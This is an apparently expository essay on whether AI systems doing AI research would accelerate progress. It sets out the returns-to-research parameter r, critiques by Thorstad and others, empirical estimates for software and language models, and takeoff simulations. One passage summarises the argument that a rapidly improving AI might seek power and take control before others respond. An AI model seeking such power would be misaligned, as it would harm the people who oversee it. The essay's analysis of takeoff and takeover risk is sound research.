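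Long training runs could therefore give people more time to respond before AI passes human level, though alignment research may also need long sequential steps. Long runs would not keep AI at human level for decades. Ten years is enough time for 40 three-month generations, and if each raised A by 30%, A would grow about 36,000-fold.

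## Whether diminishing returns stop AI that improves AI

Forty generations of AI could each raise algorithmic efficiency by 30% only if improvements didn't get harder to find. They tend to, because researchers find the easiest ones first, an effect called fishing-out. But when AI systems do the research, each improvement also increases the amount of research they can do. Progress accelerates if this extra research outweighs the growing difficulty, and otherwise slows down.

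### The threshold at r = 1

As in the models that Ord discusses, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, c. Each doubling of A then lets the same chips run, for instance, twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so research effort is:

R = c · A

Putting this into the idea production function gives the percentage growth rate of A:

(dA/dt) / A = θ · (c · A)^λ · A^(−β) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

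As long as β is positive, the growth rate rises with A if r is above 1, so progress accelerates. The growth rate falls as A rises if r is below 1 and stays the same if r is exactly 1.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8. Each doubling of A makes the next one twice as hard, so a fixed workforce would need twice as long for it. But the doubling also doubles research effort, which makes progress 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8). The next doubling therefore takes 2/1.74 times as long, or about 15% longer. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling is 41% harder than the last, but doubling effort makes progress 52% faster, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last.

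The table shows how these small differences add up if the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.6 months |
| 5th doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 10th doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| 20th doubling | 84 months | 6 months | 1.6 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 10 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |
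| First 20 doublings together | 50 years | 10 years | 5.6 years |

If r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. Ord's argument about generation time rules that out, so the last column can describe only part of the process.

If human researchers have improved AI software faster than their numbers have grown, then r is above the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these rates and concludes that r is probably above 1, but warns that software progress is very hard to measure.

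Epoch AI points out that the derivation treats labour as the only input, although researchers also need compute for experiments, and better software may not make those much cheaper. The derivation also assumes that AI gets cheaper to run as quickly as it gets cheaper to train, which Forethought considers roughly right. The idea production function belongs to only one of the two main approaches in current growth theory, according to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, although people in the effective altruism movement have almost always used it to predict the effects of advanced AI.

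### Slowing growth has no ceiling

Epoch AI borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for r above 1 and "fizzle" for r below 1. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe growth below the threshold as fizzling out. The formula doesn't imply that progress stops when r is below 1, although the word "fizzle" suggests it.

Let k = β − λ, which is positive when r is below 1, and let g be the initial growth rate of A. If A starts at 1, its growth rate at any later time is g · A^(−k). It follows that A^k increases by the same amount, k · g, every year, so after t years:

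A = (1 + k · g · t)^(1/k)

This expression has no maximum. However large a value someone names, A eventually passes it.

Suppose A initially triples every year, so g is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and k is 0.2, as in the example with an r of 0.8. After ten years, A has risen about 330-fold and its growth has slowed to about 40% a year. Without diminishing returns, A would have kept tripling, reaching 330-fold in a little over five years and 59,000-fold in ten. After a century, A is six million times its starting value and still growing about 5% a year.

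Growth in A can keep slowing without A approaching a limit. A workforce of AI researchers keeps searching after each gain, and the search gets harder only to the extent that A has risen. If progress nearly stopped, the difficulty would nearly stop rising too. A would approach a limit if the researchers stopped searching after one further gain, and each gain was smaller than the last by a fixed proportion. For example, if an AI that is 10% better found a further gain of only 9%, the resulting AI found only 8.1%, and so on, A would never reach 2.7 times its starting value.

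Automation could also bring a large jump before any slowdown. Suppose it first makes progress eight times as fast, because far more AIs than people can do the research. A then rises about 160-fold in one year, as much as it would have risen in eight years without the jump. Growth slows throughout, but it takes about four years to fall back to a tripling per year, and by then A has risen about 33,000-fold.

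These figures are illustrative, and the eightfold jump and the value of k are both assumptions. A 160-fold gain in efficiency doesn't make an AI system 160 times as intelligent. The next table shows how much the results depend on k. The second row uses the published r of 0.32 for the US economy and the third uses the estimate for corn seed research, both with λ set to 1.

| Returns to research | k | Rise in A over ten years, starting from a tripling per year | Rise in A over one year, starting eight times as fast | Time until growth falls back to a tripling per year |
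|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 1 (r = 0.8) | 0.2 | 330-fold | 160-fold | 4 years |
| US economy (r = 0.32) | 2.1 | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 4.5 months |
| Corn seed (r = 0.14) | 6.2 | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 7 weeks |

If AI research were like corn seed research, A would double only once in ten years, which would look much like a plateau. So diminishing returns could hold AI roughly in place for a decade, but only if r were far below 1. The value of r alone also doesn't determine how much A grows. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.25, r is again 0.8, but k is only 0.05, and A rises about 6,300-fold in ten years instead of 330-fold.

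All of this holds compute fixed. If developers keep adding chips, research effort grows with both compute and A, and growth no longer fades away. Writing g_c for the growth rate of compute, the steady-growth condition becomes:

g_A = r · (g_c + g_A), and therefore g_A = g_c · r / (1 − r)

At an r of 0.8, A's growth rate settles at four times that of compute, so compute growth of 20% a year would sustain growth in A of 80% a year. At an r of 0.5, A grows as fast as compute. Revenue from better AI may also pay for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if this economic feedback and the technological feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Software research can therefore contribute to an acceleration even when it is below its own threshold.

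### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom on returns to intelligence

I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965, long before anyone had estimated r for AI. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would also design better machines. In the formula, this means that R rises with A. But his argument doesn't determine β, and R rises with A even in the example where each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish three things that people often conflate: AI that can do the research, progress that accelerates without added inputs, and capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Good showed how the first might lead to the other two but gave no reason why it must.

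In 2010, David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He expected a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to a gain of significantly more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he observed that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes and criticises this defence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

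The thesis has two possible meanings. If it means that an AI twice as intelligent can do twice as much research, it is close to the assumption that R = c · A, and r can still have any value. If it means that each generation's percentage improvement is at least as large as the previous generation's, it requires r to be at least 1. Chalmers's 10% example uses the second meaning, under which the thesis assumes what he needed to prove.

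Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. First, Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is poor evidence about later stages. Second, many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, in which case intelligence and design ability are different things. Both objections are sound, and the formula suggests a third. Comparing two people at the same moment shows how research output varies with ability, but not how much harder the work becomes as the field advances, which β measures.

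In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated the difficulty of the work explicitly:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom went further and assumed that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in seven and a half months, rises a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18.

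Bostrom's terms translate into the idea production function. If λ is 1 and A is intelligence, recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1). Constant recalcitrance then means that β and r are both 1 and growth is exponential. Bostrom's stronger assumption means that β is zero, so there is no fishing-out.

He defended it by pointing to history. If computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, β would be zero. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research. He concludes that the historical record, corrected for that rise, would not support even exponential growth in intelligence.

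Thorstad is right that the research effort rose, but for chips alone his conclusion doesn't follow. Bloom and colleagues' figures give a β of about 0.2 for chips. With λ at 1, correcting Bostrom's model for this changes the speed of growth from A² to A^1.8, and any exponent above 1 still produces acceleration. Thorstad measures the research needed for each doubling of chip density, which rose, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the research needed for each added transistor, which fell enormously. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity.

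The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity starts from the same hypothesis of rapid growth. Thorstad attributes it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The argument also relies on the claims that a very intelligent system might have almost any aims and would seek power whatever they were. Thorstad disputes the growth hypothesis. If growth is slower, a single AI project is less likely to gain control before others can respond.

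### Falling research productivity as an objection

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an increasing rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim and gives several reasons to doubt it. The most relevant here is that good ideas become harder to find. The US regulator approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

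He also argues that fishing-out would affect AI researchers, because it is a feature of the problems and not of the researchers who work on them. AI may still cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge.

That is a good argument that β will stay above zero when AI takes over the research, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Thorstad cites Moore's law as a prime example of declining productivity, yet chip research has an r of about 5. If AI software had the same r and AI systems did the research, progress would accelerate even though every doubling took more work than the last.

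A commenter on an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper pointed out this mistake in a blog post where Thorstad wrote that the pace of doubling will steadily slow if each doubling is harder than the last. The commenter said that research output can grow faster than difficulty, and that the paper itself avoids the error. In the example with an r of 1.2, each doubling is 41% harder but still takes less time.

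Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI raised a similar objection when Harris presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Summary* (2024). Sevilla argued that standard growth models assume strong diminishing returns to innovation but still predict accelerating growth if AI can replace most human labour and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, because a strong enough growth assumption can always outweigh them. He offers them as one of five reasons for doubt and asks for an argument strong enough to overcome all five.

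The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad puts it on those who predict acceleration, because sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual. The commenter on the blog post replied that economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so more acceleration would continue a pattern. Thorstad had already told Sevilla that growth in this history moved from slower to faster periods but did not accelerate within any period. Neither reading of economic history provides much evidence about r for AI software, which researchers can try to measure directly.

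An estimate of r from recent years describes only those years, but a singularity in Thorstad's sense requires r to stay above 1 while A rises by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad criticizes Chalmers for relying on a single point in history, and the same criticism applies to any such estimate. He illustrates the danger of extrapolating with world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. One famous model from that period extrapolated this acceleration to an infinite population in 2026, whereas the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

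Another commenter on the blog summary asked why the acceleration would need to last, since people could lose control of events within days of AI surpassing them. One reply was that a short acceleration produces an impressive change but no real break in history. This fairly defends the word "singularity", but it makes the hypothesis less important to anyone worried about safety. In a paper announced in *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author address this point by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

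The arithmetic of the previous examples supports them. Thorstad distinguishes accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, whose rate has jumped to a higher level. A 160-fold gain in a year at an r of 0.8 is accelerated growth, and its rate is already falling. Thorstad would not count it as a singularity, but it would still achieve in one year what would take more than four years of steady annual tripling.

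Thorstad adds that even mildly diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many cycles of improvement. With an r of 0.8, the 21st doubling takes 16 times as long as the first, but A has risen about a millionfold before that doubling begins.

### Whether research ability keeps up with efficiency

The threshold of 1 assumes that research effort rises in step with A. Thorstad's evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than computing capacity challenges that assumption, and it weakens the case for acceleration more than falling research productivity does. Chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess,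 Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

To include this in the formula, let research effort rise with a power of A:

R = c · A^γ

The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(γλ−β), and progress accelerates only if γ (gamma) times r is above 1. If γ is 0.5, doubling A raises research effort by only 41%, and r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.5 would be enough with a γ of 1 but not with a γ of 0.5. If exponential gains in A bring only linear gains in research ability, γ falls towards zero as A grows, and any positive β eventually slows progress down.

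Two things weaken this evidence. First, scales of performance differ. An Elo rating, the usual measure of strength at chess, is already logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds. Second, and more importantly, effort can grow without any gain in intelligence. If an AI researcher takes half as much compute to run, a developer can run two of them with the same compute.

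A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* doubted that two copies are worth two researchers. The reader argued that identical copies bring no new training or background, and that running five copies of a chatbot doesn't make the ideas five times as good. Davidson's co-author replied that copies would work on different tasks, and gave the example of duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired people instead would soon have to accept less able candidates. On this view γ is about 1. The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company made up only of Avas to share all her blind spots.

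Both could be right, because they refer to different numbers of copies. But the losses from adding similar researchers belong in λ, and counting them again in γ would exaggerate them. If copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, λ is lower for AI research than it was for human research, and the r measured from human research is too high for AI research.

None of this produces a ceiling either. If γ were zero, AI researchers would get no better at their work as A rose, and effort would stay constant, as it would in a human profession of fixed size. Even then, with a β of 1 and A initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, A would rise twelvefold in ten years.

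### Arguments that would imply a ceiling

A lasting plateau requires a limit that more research cannot move, and the formula doesn't contain one. Two of Thorstad's other reasons for doubt come closer to describing such a limit. One is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The other is that growth eventually runs into physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are hard to cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

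The constraints on chips matter little for a software intelligence explosion, which assumes no new hardware. They matter more if developers keep adding compute, because they could reduce g_c and therefore the long-run growth of A. A software bottleneck would impose a hard limit only if researchers could find no way around it. One reader of Harris's summary argued that they usually can, because the inputs to AI progress can partly replace one another. A developer short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or spend compute on producing more. Thorstad suggests that some well-studied algorithms may already be close to the best achievable performance. If so, A has a limit, and researchers would have to measure how high it is.

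There is no particular reason to expect the limit to be near human level. Another reader of the summary argued that people are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, and that developers have repeatedly built systems far better than people at tasks such as chess and Go. The first claim is speculative, but the second is well established and counts against any general barrier at human performance, although research is a much broader skill than Go.

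Thorstad doesn't claim that such a barrier exists. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and directs his objections at claims that it will grow far beyond that level. He writes that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A cap at human level would have to prevent an AI system somewhat better at research than the best human researchers, and such a system could be within that distance.

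## Estimates of the returns to research in software and AI

With AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up if the returns parameter, r, were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Several groups have tried to measure r for software. Their central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4, and nearly all of their margins of error include 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

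Most of the estimates use the rule for steady growth, by which r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts the growth of AI efficiency at 0.92 log points a year and the growth of research effort at 0.86. A growth rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year (e^0.92) and effort 2.4-fold (e^0.86). The estimate is then:

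r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Calculating r requires logarithms because r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold in a year and effort threefold. Efficiency has then doubled 3.3 times and effort 1.6 times, so r is 2.1. Dividing the percentage increases, 900% by 200%, would wrongly give 4.5.

With an r of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2.1, slightly more than the factor of 2 that would sustain steady growth. Tadepalli's 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A doubling of research makes AI 37% more efficient at the low end of that range and almost six times as efficient at the high end.

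The division is exact only if both growth rates have been steady for a long time. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown this fast only since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Suppose effort had grown by 0.2 log points a year for decades and then by 0.86 for three years. With λ at 1, cumulative research would have grown by only about 0.45 log points a year over those three years, because at first most of the total would date from before the surge. Efficiency growth of 0.92 would then imply an r of about 2, nearly twice the simple ratio. In that case, efficiency growth would also have sped up during the three years, but the available data are too rough to show whether it did.

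### Chess and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program studied in *Estimating Idea Production*. Stockfish's developers have updated it frequently since 2013, and they estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Because extra computing time also makes Stockfish stronger, the researchers could convert each gain in strength into the computing time that would have brought the same gain. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

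With this detailed record, Epoch AI could fit the idea production function to the ups and downs of progress instead of dividing one average by another. It also had to allow for jumps, because Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Epoch AI reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so it is only weak evidence that r for chess research is less than 1.

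*Estimating Idea Production* had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software. Two are branches of AI: computer vision, in which programs identify what is in a picture, and reinforcement learning. The other two are SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under many constraints. The researchers measured effort by counting the people who had published on each subject.

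A single average can't determine both λ and β, so the researchers used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide spread of plausible values and giving more weight to those that fit the data. With so little data, the result depends partly on the starting spread. Forethought reports central values of 1.4 for vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. None is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI places more weight on the chess result.

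Forethought also roughly estimates that r is about 4 for algorithms in general, based on assumptions it calls questionable. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. Nearly half of the families of algorithms hardly improved at all, so a single figure doesn't show the very large differences between them.

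In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the first detailed estimate for language models, using the Bayesian method and counting published papers as research effort. Their central value is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision they found 1.26. Tadepalli lists both estimates alongside Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2, which is also based on vision. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough central value of 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both triple every year.

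The table collects these estimates. Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to create a system, running efficiency the compute needed to use it, and sample efficiency the amount of practice it needs to learn a task.

| Source | Field | r | Interval | Efficiency measured | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Running | Tests of changes |
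| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) | Training | Authors |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Includes 1 | Sample | Authors |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | SAT solvers | 3.5 | Includes 1 | Running | Authors |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes 1 | Running | Authors |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | About 4 | None | Running | Programmers and graduates |
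| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Training | Not stated |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Training | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Training | Papers |
| Tadepalli | AI, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Mainly running | Company staff |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | None | Training | Staff and chips |

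Most of the central values are above 1, but the eleven estimates are not all independent. Three describe computer vision over roughly the same period, and the last three for language models use overlapping efficiency data. Only one interval is entirely above 1, and it depends on treating published papers as a good measure of research at companies that publish little.

These estimates for software and AI are all well above the economy-wide figure of about 0.3, so they give little support to the idea that returns to AI research diminish as fast as returns to research across the whole economy.

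### Training a model and running it

The threshold of 1 applies to running efficiency, because the same chips can do more research when AI systems need less compute to run. Many of the estimates measure training efficiency instead, and the two can differ by a factor of two.

Suppose researchers find a way to match a language model's performance with a model half the size. The new model costs half as much to run. It also needs about half as much training text, since developers get the best results by increasing size and text together. Training therefore costs a quarter as much. If all progress were of this kind, training efficiency would double twice for each doubling of running efficiency, and an r of 1.4 for training would mean an r of 0.7 for running.

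Forethought expects the real difference between improvements in running efficiency and training efficiency to be small. Some techniques reduce the compute needed to run a model but not the compute needed to train it. But in image recognition, OpenAI found that running efficiency doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

Sample efficiency is further from what the threshold requires, because a program that learns a game from half as much practice may still need just as much compute to play it.

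The estimates also leave out most gains in what AI can do. Forethought considers new capabilities more important than efficiency, and proposes counting a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This definition is sensible for AI that already does research, but nobody can apply it to the image classifiers of 2015. If gains in capability have been large, estimates based on efficiency alone are too low.

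### How fast AI software improves

Cunningham and colleagues cite three estimates of the growth of algorithmic efficiency in language models: about 3-fold, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If effort grows as in Tadepalli's calculation, the 3-fold estimate gives an r of 1.3 and the tenfold estimate gives an r of 2.7.

The threefold figure is now partly out of date. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason. Their data also end before the first reasoning models.

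The other two figures cover all stages of training. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate from 2026 has a similarly wide range. The two estimates therefore don't contradict each other, and the gap between them is only weak evidence that progress sped up in the meantime.

According to Forethought, individual techniques applied after initial training, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, often improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. But each technique helps with particular tasks, so researchers can't simply multiply these gains together. Companies have also published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, and without that figure nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes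 from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

Falling prices are evidence of gains in running efficiency. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of using a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. It settles on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency, which is between the price figure and the training estimate of about eight months. Tadepalli instead uses a study by Gundlach and colleagues that removes the effect of hardware. For a fixed score on difficult science questions, the remaining gain was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance fell far faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test.

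The lowest estimate comes from a separate experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The remaining gain averages only 9% a year.

Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates in log points: 1.17 from prices, 0.99 from the pretraining study, 0.92 from computer vision and 0.09 from the gains that don't depend on scale. The price estimate has a weight of one half and each of the others one sixth. These weights are a judgment, and r is sensitive to them. The price estimate alone would give an r of 1.36, and the lowest estimate alone would give 0.10.

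### How fast research effort grows

AI research uses people, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, computing power for AI assistants. These inputs have grown at very different rates.

After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, and staff at AI laboratories as a whole grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli takes the 0.86 from these two figures. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year. Small groups can multiply faster than large ones, so a narrow definition of the field tends to give faster growth in effort and a lower r. *Estimating Idea Production* describes the same problem in chess, where one could count the people improving the best engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs.

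Computing power has grown faster still. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Much of this computing power goes into research. They also cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, while the rest went into experiments and other training.

To combine people and computing power, economists weight the growth of each by its share of spending:

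growth of effort = (staff share × growth of staff) + (compute share × growth of compute)

The reasoning is that a company that spends its money well keeps shifting it between the two until an extra dollar brings the same progress from either. The share spent on each input then shows how strongly research output responds to it. Ho and Whitfill assume that a third of research spending goes to staff and two thirds to compute. They use growth rates of 0.85 log points for OpenAI's staff and 1.3 for its compute spending:

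(0.33 × 0.85) + (0.67 × 1.3) ≈ 1.15

They put efficiency growth at 1.1, which makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold. When they measured effort by counting papers, they found twice that value for language models, well above the threshold. The result therefore depends on which of two reasonable measures of effort they use.

Less is known about AI assistants than about the other two inputs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues know of no public data on how much companies spend on this compute. They leave it out of their rough calculation because it was probably still a small part of the total.

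Even an input that makes up a small share of research spending can distort the ratio. Suppose efficiency and all research effort other than AI assistance each grow by 0.55 log points in six months, so that r appears to be 1. If AI assistance makes up 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold, total effort grows by 0.75 log points. The measured r is then about 0.7 until the extra work leads to discoveries, even if research has become no harder.

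The next table divides four estimates of efficiency growth by three measures of effort.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Staff across the sector (23%) | Staff at AI laboratories (2.4-fold) | Staff and compute at OpenAI (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (gains that don't depend on scale) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2.7-fold (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages, 2025 estimate) | 6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
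| Tenfold (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The combinations in the first row and first column are less sensible than the others, because the row omits most of the progress developers have made and the column gives a programmer at a small firm the same weight as a researcher at OpenAI. Without them, r still ranges from 0.9 to 2.7.

### Problems that better arithmetic cannot solve

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort. Company totals include salespeople and lawyers, and they leave out people elsewhere whose ideas the company uses. For example, residual connections, a part of the transformer design, came from computer vision. If outside research has grown more slowly than company staff, the estimates overstate the growth of research effort and understate r.

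Spending can rise faster than the amount of research it buys. A company that triples its research budget, for example, may have to offer much higher salaries to attract scarce researchers. Economists can correct for rising prices with a suitable price index, but Cunningham and colleagues find none for AI research, where the price of computing falls quickly and wages don't.

When measuring efficiency, researchers usually credit algorithms with any gains that larger training runs can't explain, including gains from better data. If companies bought much of that data from human experts, AI researchers might not be able to repeat the gains by thinking harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help produce more of the data used in later training.

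More detailed statistics don't necessarily help. A useful measure of research effort should fit the data better than the assumption that effort has no effect on progress (λ = 0). *Estimating Idea Production* reports that often no measure fits significantly better. Research effort surely affects progress, but the records are too short and noisy to show how much.

The hardest problem with these estimates is that computing power and research staff have grown together. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. Some of the progress attributed to researchers might therefore have depended on new chips, which a software intelligence explosion would not have.

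Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute accounts for two thirds of the effect of research spending and the amount of compute is fixed. More AI labour would then act only through the remaining third, so the effective r would be a third of the measured one. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their estimates would be below 1.

Even this wouldn't stop progress. With λ and β both at 1, and AI labour counting for only a third, A would still rise about 24-fold in ten years if it began by tripling every year. The correction also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. If it can't do so at all, fixed compute would prevent an acceleration whatever the value of r, and if it can do so easily, the correction is too large. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute from how companies responded to changing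 prices. They found that it could do so easily when they counted all research compute, but not at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Every estimate also applies past averages to automated research, but there is no historical evidence on whether λ and β would stay the same if research effort rose so suddenly.

### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing records and that controlled experiments would now be more useful, and they propose three kinds of experiments.

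Researchers could measure how much progress comes from data by training models on old and new data, with both old and new methods, and comparing the results. If data explained most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

Another experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and count the useful improvements each team finds. Randomizing matters because better researchers tend to be given more compute, which could otherwise explain why teams with more of it do better. If teams with little compute did almost as well as the others, a fixed stock of compute would do little to slow automated research.

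The last would test whether methods discovered in small, cheap training runs also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could do most of their work with little compute. But only someone who can afford to train a leading model can carry out the final step of the test, which is checking that a method works at that size.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers as well as the compute, and offer two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of human teams, or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected little from doubling researchers alone but a great deal from doubling both, compute would likely be the bottleneck. Their answers would be opinions, though informed by making these choices every month.

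Some of this work has begun. Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment of the third kind by retraining older designs, although they had to extrapolate from small models to the largest ones. METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, but it used a single small model and did not vary the compute at random. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to produce data by randomising amounts of labour and compute. They also asked for figures that companies already have, including the compute used to train each model since 2024, the number of research staff, and spending on experiments and AI assistance.

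## Models that combine diminishing returns with AI feedback

The returns parameter, r, determines whether AI research on a fixed stock of chips would speed up or slow down, but not how much faster research would become at first, how long an acceleration would last or where progress would end. Four recent models address the last three questions by combining diminishing returns with the ways better AI speeds up research.

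### Simulating an acceleration with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. From then on, AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check whether the work is safe. The simulation has four uncertain inputs, so they run it many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

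| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based on several guesses. Five AI researchers gave overall estimates that imply software progress about 10 times as fast, but their separate estimates for each source of the gain imply 28 times. The idea production function gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 times, lower than all three, partly because weaker AI systems may take the easiest gains before full automation arrives.

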